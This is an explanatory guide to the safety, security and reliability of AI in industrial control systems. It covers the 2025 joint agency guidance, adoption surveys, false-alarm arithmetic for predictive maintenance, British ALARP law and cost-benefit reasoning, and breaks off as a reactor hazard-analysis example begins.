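# Managing the security, safety and reliability risks of AI in industrial control systems

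## What industrial control systems do and where AI enters them

An industrial control system (ICS) runs an industrial process by measuring what is happening in equipment such as pipes, furnaces or turbines, comparing that with what the engineers want, and adjusting the equipment. Power stations, waterworks, refineries and factories depend on these systems. They are a type of operational technology (OT), which covers every programmable system that monitors or controls physical equipment, including the ventilation and door locks in an office block. Plant owners have used automatic control and statistics for many years, and are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) that learns from plant data. Some of these AI systems predict when a machine will fail, some advise the operators, and some adjust the process directly.

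Owners of industrial control systems hope AI will bring less downtime, lower costs and better decisions. In return, they accept new kinds of failure in systems where a wrong value can injure someone or cut off a town's water. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and seven other government agencies published joint guidance on these benefits and risks, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

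### One control loop

A chemical plant might need to keep a tank of liquid at 80 °C by passing steam through a coil. The parts that do this are much the same in any plant, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes them in its September 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*.

A sensor in the tank measures 78 °C and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer close to the equipment. The PLC compares the reading with the target of 80 °C, called the set point, and calculates how far to open the steam valve. A common method adds three terms: one proportional to the current error of two degrees, one to the error accumulated so far, and one to the speed at which the error is changing. The PLC sends the result to an actuator, here the motor on the valve. More steam flows, the temperature rises, the sensor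 takes a new reading, and the loop repeats. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

The operator normally monitors the process and changes the set point through a screen, called the human-machine interface, rather than adjusting the valve directly. A database called the data historian stores the readings. The historian isn't needed to keep the tank at 80 °C, but it is important for AI because a model that predicts failures needs a long record to learn from.

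Loops can also be stacked, so that a supervisory loop chooses the set point for the loop beneath it, for instance by raising the tank to 82 °C when the product thickens. A distributed control system (DCS) coordinates loops in this way on a single site. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system does so over long distances, such as along a pipeline or across a power grid, and may collect data from its field stations every 5 or 60 seconds. Stacking makes it easy to add AI to control, because software with no connection to the valve can still steer the process by choosing the PLC's set point.

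If the steam valve sticks open, the PLC's command to close it has no effect. Hazardous plants therefore have a safety instrumented system (SIS), which uses its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed limit. The SIS does not improve production and may go years without having to act. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from the rest of the control system so that a fault in one could not disable the other. NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate, which gives operators more information but reduces that separation.

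### Where AI sits in the Purdue Model

The Purdue Model sorts a company's devices and networks into levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the head office at the top. CISA and its partners used it in their joint guidance to show where AI can be used. The table below gives one of their examples for each level.

| Level | What sits there | One AI use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Readings from the devices serve to train predictive models |
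| 1: Local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | A small, pre-trained model inside the controller detects abnormal behaviour |
| 2: Local supervisory | SCADA, DCS and operators' screens | A model picks up early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operators |
| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Historians and production management systems | A model forecasts from historian data when equipment will need maintenance |
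| 4 and 5: Enterprise and business networks | Office systems and company-wide analysis | Language models or AI agents improve workflows between engineering and the business |

The agencies' table lists both established and potential uses without marking which is which, so a use listed there may not be established yet. The agencies say predictive models are generally used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant.

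The level where software sits doesn't determine what it can do. A model on an office server can change a set point if the network gives it a path to the plant, while a model inside a PLC may only raise an alert.

### Why a plant is not an office network

When an office server crashes, people lose an afternoon's work, but a control system that fails can release a toxic gas or wreck a turbine. NIST therefore puts human safety first in OT, followed by protection of the process, whereas in ordinary information technology (IT) it puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first.

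Industrial control systems also have tighter deadlines than office systems. A maintenance forecast for next month can arrive ten minutes late without harm, but a control loop that completes each cycle in milliseconds cannot wait for a response from a distant data centre. CISA and its partners warn that AI may miss a plant's strict deadlines, and that the problem grows when the AI takes an active part in control.

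NIST puts the working life of OT at 10 to 15 years, with some systems lasting more than 20, compared with three to five years for office equipment. On those figures, a controller installed in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, will stay in use until sometime between 2032 and 2037. Older devices often lack the memory and computing power for encryption or error logging. Many also lack standard data formats, so engineers may have to do a lot of conversion before they can train a model on the devices' data.

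Operators also have few chances to stop a plant. They schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the plant must test a software change before it is installed. Operators usually cannot reboot a system just to see if that fixes a problem. Known security flaws can therefore go unpatched for a long time, and permanently in the oldest equipment, for which vendors no longer issue patches. These constraints are a problem for machine learning, because a model needs updating as the plant changes.

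An owner also can't simply apply office security practices to a plant. A screen that locks after three wrong passwords is sensible in an accounts department but dangerous in a control room during an emergency. NIST states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." The draft of the next edition, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), also aims to improve security while meeting a plant's needs for performance, reliability and safety. NIST took comments on the draft until 30 November.

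### Safety, security, reliability and performance

An owner who adds AI to a plant weighs four goals, and the plant can fall short on any one of them while meeting the other three.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable physical harm to people, property or the environment. A system can be unsafe even without an intruder, a breakdown or a stop in production. For example, a vent may release steam exactly when its designers intended but scald a worker because they routed a walkway too close to it. The agencies tie the word more closely to functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system acting correctly when needed, which the international standard IEC 61508 covers.

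Security means protecting systems and data against unauthorised access, alteration and disruption. An intruder who copies a plant's network diagrams and control logic without changing anything harms only security, not safety or reliability. The plant runs as before, but the copied files stay useful for years and would help in planning a later attack.

Reliability is a system's ability to do its required job without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. A server that forecasts bearing failures is unreliable if it crashes every few days and stays down for an hour. Its forecasts may still be accurate while it runs, and the maintenance crew, who plan weeks ahead, may lose nothing by waiting.

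Performance is how well the system does its job while it is working, measured against a target such as output, product quality or energy per tonne. If a model holds the tank at 82 °C when 80 °C would do, it wastes steam. This is only a performance problem, because the temperature is still within the permitted range, nobody gets hurt, nothing fails and no outsider gains access.

Real events usually affect more than one goal. An intruder who raises the set point breaches security first and may then damage the other three. The goals can also conflict. A protection system that shuts the plant down at the slightest doubt loses a lot of production. With AI, the difficulty is that a gain in performance may appear in the first month's energy bill, while a loss of safety may be a slightly higher chance of a rare accident, which operators would not detect from years of good results.

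### Kinds of AI, and how much they may do

The word AI covers software of very different kinds, and a worn pump bearing is enough to show the differences.

With conventional statistics, an engineer chooses a formula, such as a straight line relating vibration to hours of use, and estimates its parameters from past readings, so the assumptions are easy to see. With machine learning, the software learns from data how vibration, temperature, load and dozens of other readings together precede a failure, without the engineer choosing a formula. It can learn relationships that no straight line would fit. This improves accuracy in complicated cases but makes it somewhat harder to see why the model gave a particular answer. The model may also do badly in conditions missing from its training data.

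A large language model (LLM) takes a question in ordinary language and generates an answer. It could summarise ten years of maintenance notes on the pump, but the summary might describe a repair that never happened. Developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same question can produce different answers. That is tolerable in a summary but a poor fit for control. NIST points out that some control systems need responses that are the same every time.

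An AI agent starts actions itself. After predicting a bearing failure, it might check the stock of spares, book a crew and reschedule the week's production. Agents may run on LLMs, other machine-learning models or a combination.

CISA and its partners focus on machine learning, LLMs and agents because these raise harder safety and security questions, but they say owners may also apply the advice to older techniques. Their definition of AI is broad enough to include ladder logic, the rule-based programming that PLCs have run for decades, and even some safety instrumented systems. An owner who asks a supplier whether a product "contains AI" may therefore learn very little. It would be more useful to ask which technique the product uses and what data the supplier trained it on.

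The risk to the plant, though, often depends less on the technique than on how much authority the AI is given. Advisory AI, which the agencies call "passive", produces output that a person decides whether to act on. Active AI changes the process or its control settings without a person approving each change. The same model is advisory if it recommends 78 °C and an operator types in the new value, but active if its output changes the set point directly.

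Some arrangements look advisory but are active. For example, an operator might approve a range of 78 to 82 °C once, in the morning, and the model then moves the set point within that range all day. Nobody approves the individual changes, so the AI is active, within limits. Similarly, a model that raises an alarm is advisory, but it becomes active if an engineer connects the alarm to a shut-off valve. No person can approve a change every few milliseconds, so any AI in the fastest loops must be active, and advisory AI makes sense only at the slower supervisory levels.

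The agencies urge caution with active AI because a problem can grow before operators notice it. With advisory AI, an operator can check another gauge before acting, though how much this helps depends on the operator's time and skill.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre led the writing and published the document on 3 December 2025. Their partners were the Artificial Intelligence Security Center of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the national cybersecurity bodies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. All nine work in cybersecurity, intelligence or policing. No industrial safety regulator signed the document, which is relevant to its advice on physical hazards.

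The agencies also acknowledge contributions from BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, and from unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations. Of the six companies, only BP runs large industrial plants of the kind in question. The other five sell networking or security products.

The advice falls under four principles:

1. Understand AI: its particular risks, how developers should build it securely, and what staff need to learn about it.
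2. Consider AI use in the OT domain: whether there is a business case, how to protect plant data, what to demand of vendors, and how to fit new software to old equipment.
3. Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks: who answers for what, how the AI fits into existing security work, and how to test it.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices: monitoring, human involvement in important decisions, and a way to carry on when the AI fails.

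The agencies state that following the document is voluntary and that it overrides no existing law, so an owner who follows it must still meet whatever safety and security law applies to the plant. The document has influence because nine agencies in seven countries agreed on the text, and an engineer can cite it when a supplier or a finance director wants to move faster.

The document's stated aim is a "balanced integration" of AI into the systems that control vital services. NSA (2025), which announced the document, is more specific and says owners should integrate AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. Neither text gives a formula for weighing the two. The agencies list the benefits and risks to consider and leave the decision to the owner, who knows the plant.

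### How much AI plants use in 2026

There seems to be no reliable count of the plants where AI advises operators or changes set points. Official statistics mostly count companies rather than plants, and they include a company as an AI user even if it only uses a chatbot to draft emails.

In the United States, 19.8% of businesses were using AI as of 3 May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", but it then widened the question to cover any business function. The newer figure is therefore an even weaker guide to AI use on the factory floor than the old one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of extra questions in the same survey about where businesses used AI. Manufacturing lagged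 behind information, finance and professional services. Among businesses that used AI, 52% had it in sales and marketing, while production was one of the functions least likely to have it. About 117,000 businesses answered, only around a tenth of those asked.

European figures look higher for electricity and utility companies. In 2025, 34% of those in the EU used at least one AI technology, compared with 20% of all companies, according to Eurostat data in data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. These figures also count AI used anywhere in the company, and the most common use across all sectors was the analysis of written text. The OECD described adoption in manufacturing as "modest and highly fragmented", based on a literature review and interviews with European companies and business associations up to April 2025.

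The best survey of actual plants predates ChatGPT. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 US manufacturing establishments. As of 2021, 22.8% used any AI, and the share was far lower after accounting for how intensively each plant used it. Plants most often named cost and the lack of a suitable use as the obstacles. The answers deserve more trust than most because the survey was compulsory and asked about plants.

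Vendor surveys give much larger numbers. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) is based on a survey of about 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries, conducted with the agency Sapio Research. It reports that 20% of organisations had mature, scaled deployments of AI in their industrial operations, 41% had broad deployments across several sites, 25% had early deployments, and 14% were exploring or running pilots. These categories add up to 100%, so the published results leave out firms that use no AI at all. The survey covered only firms with more than $100 million in annual revenue, and 44% of respondents worked in IT departments, compared with 11% in operations or production and 3% in OT. Cisco also sells the networks that the report recommends. The survey may fairly reflect what managers at large, interested companies believe about their own progress, but it cannot be used to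 estimate the share of plants that use AI.

Cisco also argues that wider use of AI requires moving from workflows with a human in the loop to decisions that pass from machine to machine. The joint guidance, to which Cisco contributed, recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. The two positions can be reconciled for low-risk jobs such as sorting parcels, but for a refinery, Cisco's commercial advice conflicts with the official guidance.

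Another vendor-sponsored survey shows how much adoption figures depend on wording. In Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT cybersecurity, and 7.9% had deployed it for more than one such purpose. Both figures cover security tools, so a plant could be in the 7.9% without using any AI in its industrial process.

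The evidence on active AI is mostly testimony. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that manufacturers, grid operators and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some early adopters are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security monitoring for such sites, so he sees them up close but also stands to gain from alarm. The article gives no count of the plants involved.

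## Deciding whether AI is worth using for a given job

An owner can't settle this decision by copying other plants, since nobody has a reliable count of where AI runs equipment, let alone where it does so well. The decision has to start from one job at one plant. CISA and its partners advise owners to check whether an established technology already meets the need before they turn to something newer and more complex. They want the comparison to cover security, performance, complexity, cost and the effect on safety. The agencies give no numbered procedure, but their advice and older practice in safety engineering fit into five steps:

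1. State the function the plant needs, without mentioning AI.
2. Find the best established way of providing it, and how well that works.
3. Set the minimum safety and security requirements that every option must meet.
4. Estimate the benefit and the lifetime cost of the options that meet them.
5. Approve the AI, pilot it or refuse it.

### The function and the established method

"We need a month's notice of a generator failure, so that a crew and the parts are ready" states a function, while "We need AI on the generators" does not. The functional statement leaves room for other options, such as a vibration sensor with a fixed alarm limit, a quarterly oil sample or a spare generator. Stating the function also exposes weak plans early. For example, a month's notice is much less useful if the replacement part takes 90 days to arrive.

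Maintenance managers already choose among three approaches. In reactive maintenance, they repair a machine after it fails. In preventive maintenance, they service it on a schedule, by date or hours of use. In predictive maintenance, they act when measurements suggest its condition is getting worse. Predictive maintenance doesn't require AI, because a technician with a vibration meter can do it.

Thomas and Weiss, in *Maintenance Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques in Manufacturing Machinery*, compared reactive, preventive and predictive maintenance using survey answers from 71 US manufacturers. The half that relied least on reactive maintenance had 52.7% less unplanned downtime than the other half. Within that half, the plants that leaned towards predictive maintenance had 18.5% less unplanned downtime than those that leaned towards preventive maintenance.

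The second comparison has about 18 plants in each group, and neither comparison establishes causation. A well-managed plant may both buy better monitoring and have fewer breakdowns for other reasons. Still, the larger difference is between plants that mostly wait for failures and plants that mostly don't, and an owner can move from the first group to the second without AI, through routine scheduled maintenance such as lubrication.

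Few published trials seem to compare AI with a simple alarm limit on the same working machines. An owner with a few years of historian data can make a rough comparison by counting how many past failures each method would have caught. If the AI project adds new sensors, the fixed limit should use them too, or the owner will credit the model with improvements that came from the sensors.

Official guidance on such comparisons is not yet available. In April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* that NIST was developing guidance for infrastructure operators that would cover the trade-offs between competing techniques.

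### The agencies' generator case

CISA and its partners work through one example decision in their guidance. A fictional organisation has high downtime and maintenance costs when its industrial generators fail, and wants an AI system that detects potential failures 30 days ahead. The stakeholders are the operations team that schedules maintenance, the staff who repair and replace generators, and the equipment owners who bear the cost. The system needs past sensor readings and maintenance records, and it must be able to process large amounts of plant data in near-real time and reliably detect coming failures.

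The organisation also sets three safety and security conditions:

- The system protects the collected data in transit and in storage, and logs any access or change.
- Collecting the data takes up no more than 80% of network bandwidth.
- False alarms are rare, and alarms come with enough context for operators to act on them without fatigue.

The project succeeds if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness rises by 10%.

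This is a useful template, mainly because it makes the owner write down targets before a vendor supplies them. But it includes no comparison with an established method, although the agencies ask for one on the same page. Only the bandwidth condition has a number, so nobody could say whether a system's false alarms were "rare" enough. The 25% target is also ambitious for a plant that already services its generators on a schedule, given the 18.5% difference Thomas and Weiss found.

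The success measures overlap. Engineers usually calculate overall equipment effectiveness by multiplying the share of planned time a machine runs, its speed relative to the ideal, and the share of its output that is good. Avoiding an hour of downtime therefore improves both the downtime figure and overall equipment effectiveness, so an owner who gives each a money value and adds them up will count that hour twice.

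The most serious gap is in the statement of risk. The agencies name only the risk that poor predictions will lead the plant to replace equipment prematurely, which is the result of a false alarm. They leave out the opposite error, in which the model raises no alarm and the generator fails. A missed failure can cost far more, and the savings target makes this error more likely to matter. The easiest way to cut maintenance costs by 15% is to drop scheduled inspections on machines the model classifies as healthy. If one of those machines then fails from a fault an inspector would have found, the plant is worse off than before it bought the system.

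Elsewhere in the document, the agencies tell owners to learn what false positives and false negatives to expect, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of true positives. The case would be much better if it followed that advice. For example, it might require the system to catch nine in ten failures, and keep the existing inspections until the system has shown that it can.

### How many alarms would be right

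The base rate is how often an event occurs, and for generator failures it is low. In this invented example, a company has 40 generators and a model scores each one every week, making 2,080 predictions a year. Four generators fail during the year, and the model scores each of them four times in the month before it fails, so 16 predictions should raise an alarm and 2,064 should not. The model has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it raises an alarm in 90% of the cases when it should. Its false-positive rate is 2%, meaning it also raises an alarm in 2% of the cases when it should not.

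| | Failure within the month | No failure within the month | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 14.4 | 41.3 | 55.7 |
| No alarm | 1.6 | 2,022.7 | 2,024.3 |
| Total | 16 | 2,064 | 2,080 |

The maintenance crew gets about one alarm a week, and only one in four is correct, which would surprise a manager who had read "90% sensitivity, 2% false positives" in a brochure. The model is right in about 2,037 of 2,080 cases, so a vendor could also truthfully advertise 98% accuracy, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 2,064, or 99%.

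The general formula appears in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026). If p is the share of cases in which the event is coming, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right, known as precision, is

precision = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

When p is small, the second term in the denominator dominates unless f is even smaller. Better sensitivity hardly helps, since even a model that caught every failure would have a precision of only 28% here. For 80% of the alarms to be right, there could be at most 3.6 false alarms alongside the 14.4 true ones. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.17% (3.6 out of 2,064), nearly twelve times lower than the brochure's.

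Published results look much like the invented ones. Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, trained a neural network to reproduce the sensor readings of healthy aircraft engines in a NASA simulation, so that a poor reproduction would signal a fault. On the simplest set of engines, the network caught 98% of the faulty periods and raised false alarms in 3.4% of the healthy ones. About one alarm in five was right. On the two sets where engines ran under six operating conditions, roughly one alarm in three was right, but the network caught only 80% and 73% of the faulty periods. A generator that follows changing demand probably resembles those harder sets.

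Some of the false alarms may have been early warnings. The simulation did not record when each engine began to deteriorate, so the researchers labelled the last tenth of its life as faulty.

Sánchez and colleagues propose reducing short-lived false alarms by raising an alarm only after the error has stayed above its limit for five measurements in a row. Two in a row might be enough for the generators. This would cut a 2% false alarm rate to 0.04% if false alarms were independent, but they seldom are, because a loose sensor that triggers one this week will probably trigger another next week. Waiting for the second score would also use up a week of the 30 days' notice.

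### What a wrong alarm costs

A system with a precision of one in four can still be worth using. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses representative costs for computer-controlled machine tools of $25,000 for a missed failure and $500 for a false alarm. If those costs applied to the generators, 41 false alarms would cost $20,500 a year, less than a single missed failure. The system would then be worth using if it prevented one failure a year that the old method would have missed, even with three in four of the crew's visits wasted. But if checking each alarm meant taking a generator out of service at a cost of $5,000, the false alarms would cost $205,000, about twice as much as all four failures.

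The same reasoning can guide how sensitive to make the model. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) contains a simple cost model for this. It takes κ as the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed faulty period, R as the sensitivity and P as the precision. The expected cost per faulty period, counted in missed periods, is then

C = κ × R × (1 − P) ÷ P + (1 − R)

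For the invented generator model, this comes to 2.58κ + 0.10. Suppose the vendor could also supply a stricter setting that catches only 60% of the faulty weeks but has a false-positive rate of 0.2%. About 70% of its alarms would be correct, and its cost would be 0.26κ + 0.40. The two settings cost the same when κ is about 0.13, so the better choice depends on what each mistake costs the plant. The sensitive setting is cheaper if a false alarm costs less than about 13% of a missed warning, and the strict setting is cheaper if it costs more.

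The formula treats every week separately, but in a real plant the timing of the first alarm matters most, and four alarms about one worn bearing may need only one visit. It also leaves out how repeated false alarms affect operators' attention.

### Minimum requirements before trade-offs

When they have several options and several goals, many organisations score each option against each goal, multiply the scores by weights and pick the option with the highest total. The table illustrates this method for the generators, using invented scores out of ten and equal weights.

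| Option | Safety | Security | Reliability | Savings | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed vibration alarm | 8 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6.75 |
| Advisory AI that recommends maintenance | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7.00 |
| Active AI that also adjusts the load | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 7.25 |

The active AI ranks first despite a safety score of 3 because its savings offset the danger. Different weights would change the ranking, but with any set of weights, a large enough profit can outweigh poor safety. The savings also often go to people other than those near the generator, who face the danger.

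Fixed minimum requirements prevent this. The owner might require that no fault in the AI can push a generator past its safe load, and that nobody can reach the generator's controls from the internet through the AI system. An option that fails either requirement is rejected, however much it saves. The owner then weighs cost, reliability and performance among the remaining options. In the table, a minimum safety score of 6 would remove the active AI and leave a reasonable choice between the advisory AI and the fixed alarm.

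Established high-risk industries work in a similar way. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. The paper is about the most advanced general-purpose AI, but some of the industries it examines run plants.

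*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) gives a small-scale example from a data centre, where engineers predicted failures among more than 10,000 graphics processors for a month. Each alert meant moving work to other machines, running diagnostics and inspecting the hardware. The engineers therefore set a minimum share of failures that the model had to catch, then chose the alert threshold that met this minimum with the highest precision (the share of alerts that were correct). They published the precision but not the share of failures caught, because the total number of failures was confidential. A plant owner should not accept that omission from a vendor, because without the second figure the owner can't tell what share of failures the model missed.

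Minimum requirements have drawbacks too. They reject an option that falls just short of a threshold, and a long list of them can reject every option. The list should therefore be short and include only requirements the owner would not relax for any benefit. An option that fails can also be revised. For example, the active AI might pass if it sent its load changes to an operator for approval.

### As low as reasonably practicable

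Even after meeting a minimum, employers are required by British law to keep reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The idea goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it, in money, time or trouble. The owner could leave out a safety measure only if the sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

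The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Britain, treats this as a deliberate bias towards safety. A safeguard is still compulsory if it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents. HSE has no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but it describes rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from a 1987 public inquiry. For risks to workers, a safeguard may be required even if it costs up to three times the value of its benefits. For risks to the public, the factor is two where the risk is low and ten where it is high. HSE does not consider whether the individual firm can afford the safeguard.

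Most decisions are made without a calculation. HSE expects owners to follow recognised good practice first. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020) sets out the same sequence for major-hazard pipelines: operators should comply with good practice, support it with risk analysis where necessary, and consider further measures where the risk to people nearby is more than broadly acceptable. At major-hazard chemical sites, the law requires "all measures necessary", which HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* treats as equivalent to reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

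When owners do calculate how much to spend on removing a risk, the method is simple. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical process whose explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The estimated chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE multiplies the number of people in each group by a money value (£1,336,800 for a death, at 2003 prices), adds the results, then multiplies the total by the yearly chance and by 25 to get £9,283. After multiplying this by ten because the consequences are severe, HSE finds that the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the risk.

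ALARP can count for or against using AI. If the AI is there to save money, the owner must add safeguards against the risks it brings, unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The owner can't leave out a £20,000 device that holds the generator within its safe load just because it reduces the savings. But if the AI would itself reduce a danger, ALARP is a reason to adopt it. HSE tells its inspectors that new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable. It also deducts a measure's savings from its cost, so an AI safety measure that largely pays for itself would be hard to reject as too expensive.

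Replacing an existing protection with AI is harder to justify. HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as an argument against good practice unless the alternative is unequivocally at least as effective. It also rejects a significantly cheaper option that protects people less. If a new measure creates a different hazard, the owner must control that hazard, and must drop the measure if the new hazard is still more dangerous than the old one after it has been controlled. For instance, a camera system that spares inspectors a dangerous climb may open a network path to the controls, so the owner has to compare the risk of the climb with the harm an intruder could do.

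Economists and lawyers criticise ALARP for different reasons. Economists would normally approve a safety measure only if its benefits at least equal its costs, so a rule that demands spending two or ten times the benefit looks wasteful to them. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) set out to resolve this conflict. Lawyers have questioned ALARP's legal foundation. SHP, a British magazine for safety professionals, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim rather than a criminal case, and that it came before the 1974 Act that HSE now enforces.

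An engineer's objection to quantifying risk matters most for AI. In *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, Miller (2019) argues that risk figures for rare industrial accidents are guesswork, because too few have happened to supply statistics for any particular kind of plant. He is just as critical of risk matrices, the coloured grids that plot likelihood against consequence, because people mean different things by "unlikely". He also says British law does not require owners to quantify risk, since the only regulations that once required it, those for offshore installations, no longer do. He wants owners to replace the figures and matrices with a reasoned argument about hazards and controls.

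The explosion example partly supports him. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100,000, the limit on spending would be £930,000, and inspecting the plant would not show which figure was right. The chance is even harder to estimate for a new AI model, which has no accident history. HSE concedes part of the point by asking for calculations with varied assumptions and saying that a cost-benefit analysis alone can't prove that a risk is ALARP or justify an intolerable one. An owner can therefore start with good practice, then add further safeguards unless their cost is out of all proportion, without relying on the exact figures.

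British health and safety law applies to AI as it does to any other technology. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) requires a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, and controls to reduce the risks, including those from cyber threats, so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE planned to publish new guidance on AI in 2026/27. Owners outside Britain need to check their own law, but the same reasoning applies.

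### Lifetime cost

The vendor's price is only part of the cost of an AI system. HSE's checklist also includes installation, operation, training, additional maintenance and any shutdown needed solely to fit the new equipment. CISA and its partners add the hardware and software for processing the data, and the extra security needed because a larger system gives intruders more to attack. They also ask whether the organisation has the capacity to maintain an AI system. Maintenance may be the largest cost, because the organisation needs people who can retrain the model when the plant changes. There seem to be no published figures for this cost in a working plant, so an owner has to get them from the vendor in writing or from another customer.

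Upkeep can easily determine whether a system is worth using. In another invented example, the generator system costs $200,000 to install and $60,000 a year to maintain. The company spends $500,000 a year on maintenance and loses $100,000 to generator failures. If the system meets the agencies' targets of 15% and 25%, it saves $75,000 on maintenance and $25,000 on failures, or $100,000 a year.

Money in later years is worth less than money now, so the owner discounts it. At 3.5% a year, which HSE quotes as the UK Treasury's rate, ten yearly payments of $1 are worth about $8.32 today. The savings are then worth $832,000 and the costs $699,000, a gain of $133,000. The gain disappears if upkeep costs more than about $76,000 a year, or if the 15% doesn't include the visits to false alarms. At $20,500 a year, those visits cost $170,000 over the ten years after discounting.

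A proposal is weak if it looks worthwhile only with the vendor's own figures. HSE expects owners to vary the uncertain figures whenever they use a calculation to reject a safety measure, and doing so is just as useful when they are considering buying an AI system.

### When the present method is the greater danger

A plant that rejects AI keeps its present method, which has its own risks. A company that repairs its generators only after they fail risks surprise outages, rushed repairs and perhaps a hospital running on backup power. NIST, citing the Thomas and Weiss survey, reports that the quarter of manufacturers most reliant on reactive maintenance had 3.3 times more downtime. On average, 45.7% of a manufacturer's maintenance was reactive.

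HSE's rule is to compare each option with the present situation. This helps avoid the common mistake of comparing the AI with a perfect method that nobody uses. If the current crew finds only half of all failures, a model that misses one in ten looks good, even though it would look dangerous beside an ideal inspector. The present method must also meet the minimum requirements. If it doesn't, the owner must change something even if they reject the AI.

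An owner with an unsafe reactive maintenance regime does not necessarily need AI to fix it. Scheduled servicing can start next month, while a model may need a year of data and testing. The case for AI is strongest where the established methods have all been tried and fall short, for example where faults develop between inspections, or where every inspection sends a person into a hot or toxic space. Even then, urgency justifies temporary protection, such as a lower maximum load, but not the use of a system that fails the minimum requirements.

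### Approve, pilot or refuse

Approval makes sense when the AI meets every minimum requirement, beats the best established method on the plant's own data, and still pays for itself under less favourable assumptions. Whoever accepts the residual risk should sign the approval, which should record the job, the expected error rates and the conditions for withdrawal. CISA and its partners ask owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems. These are easiest to agree on before anyone's career depends on the project.

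A pilot suits a promising system with an important unknown that a trial can resolve safely. For the generators, the model could receive copies of the sensor data for a year while the crew kept to its old schedule. This would give the owner about 2,000 scores from healthy weeks, which is plenty to measure the false-alarm rate, but only four failures. A model that catches half of all failures would have a one-in-sixteen chance of catching all four, so a perfect record would not justify ending the inspections. To justify that, the owner would need older failure records or a longer trial. The owner should also write down beforehand what result would end the pilot, or it may turn into permanent use that nobody approved.

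The owner should decide against AI when a simpler method does the job, when the AI can't meet a minimum requirement even if redesigned, or when the plant has nobody to look after it. The owner should record the downsides of that decision, such as the failures the plant expects to keep having, and set a date to reconsider it. AI is improving quickly, and a system that raised 41 false alarms a year may soon have a successor that raises four.

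## Finding the ways an AI component can cause harm

A minimum requirement such as "no fault in the AI can push the generator past its safe load" is only as good as the owner's list of faults. Engineers make these lists through hazard analysis, and two of its methods are useful for AI. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through the ways each value in a plant could go wrong. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in particular situations. Both methods were made for systems that people design part by part, so they need additions when a component has learned its behaviour from data.

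### A reactor that produces its own heat

In this invented example, two liquids react in a stirred vessel and give off heat, which cold water in a surrounding jacket carries away. Operators have always kept the reactor at about 80 °C. The owner wants to add an optimiser, a machine-learning model trained on three years of historian data that selects a new temperature set point every five minutes to get the most product. The optimiser is active AI because a PLC adjusts the water valve to reach each set point it selects.

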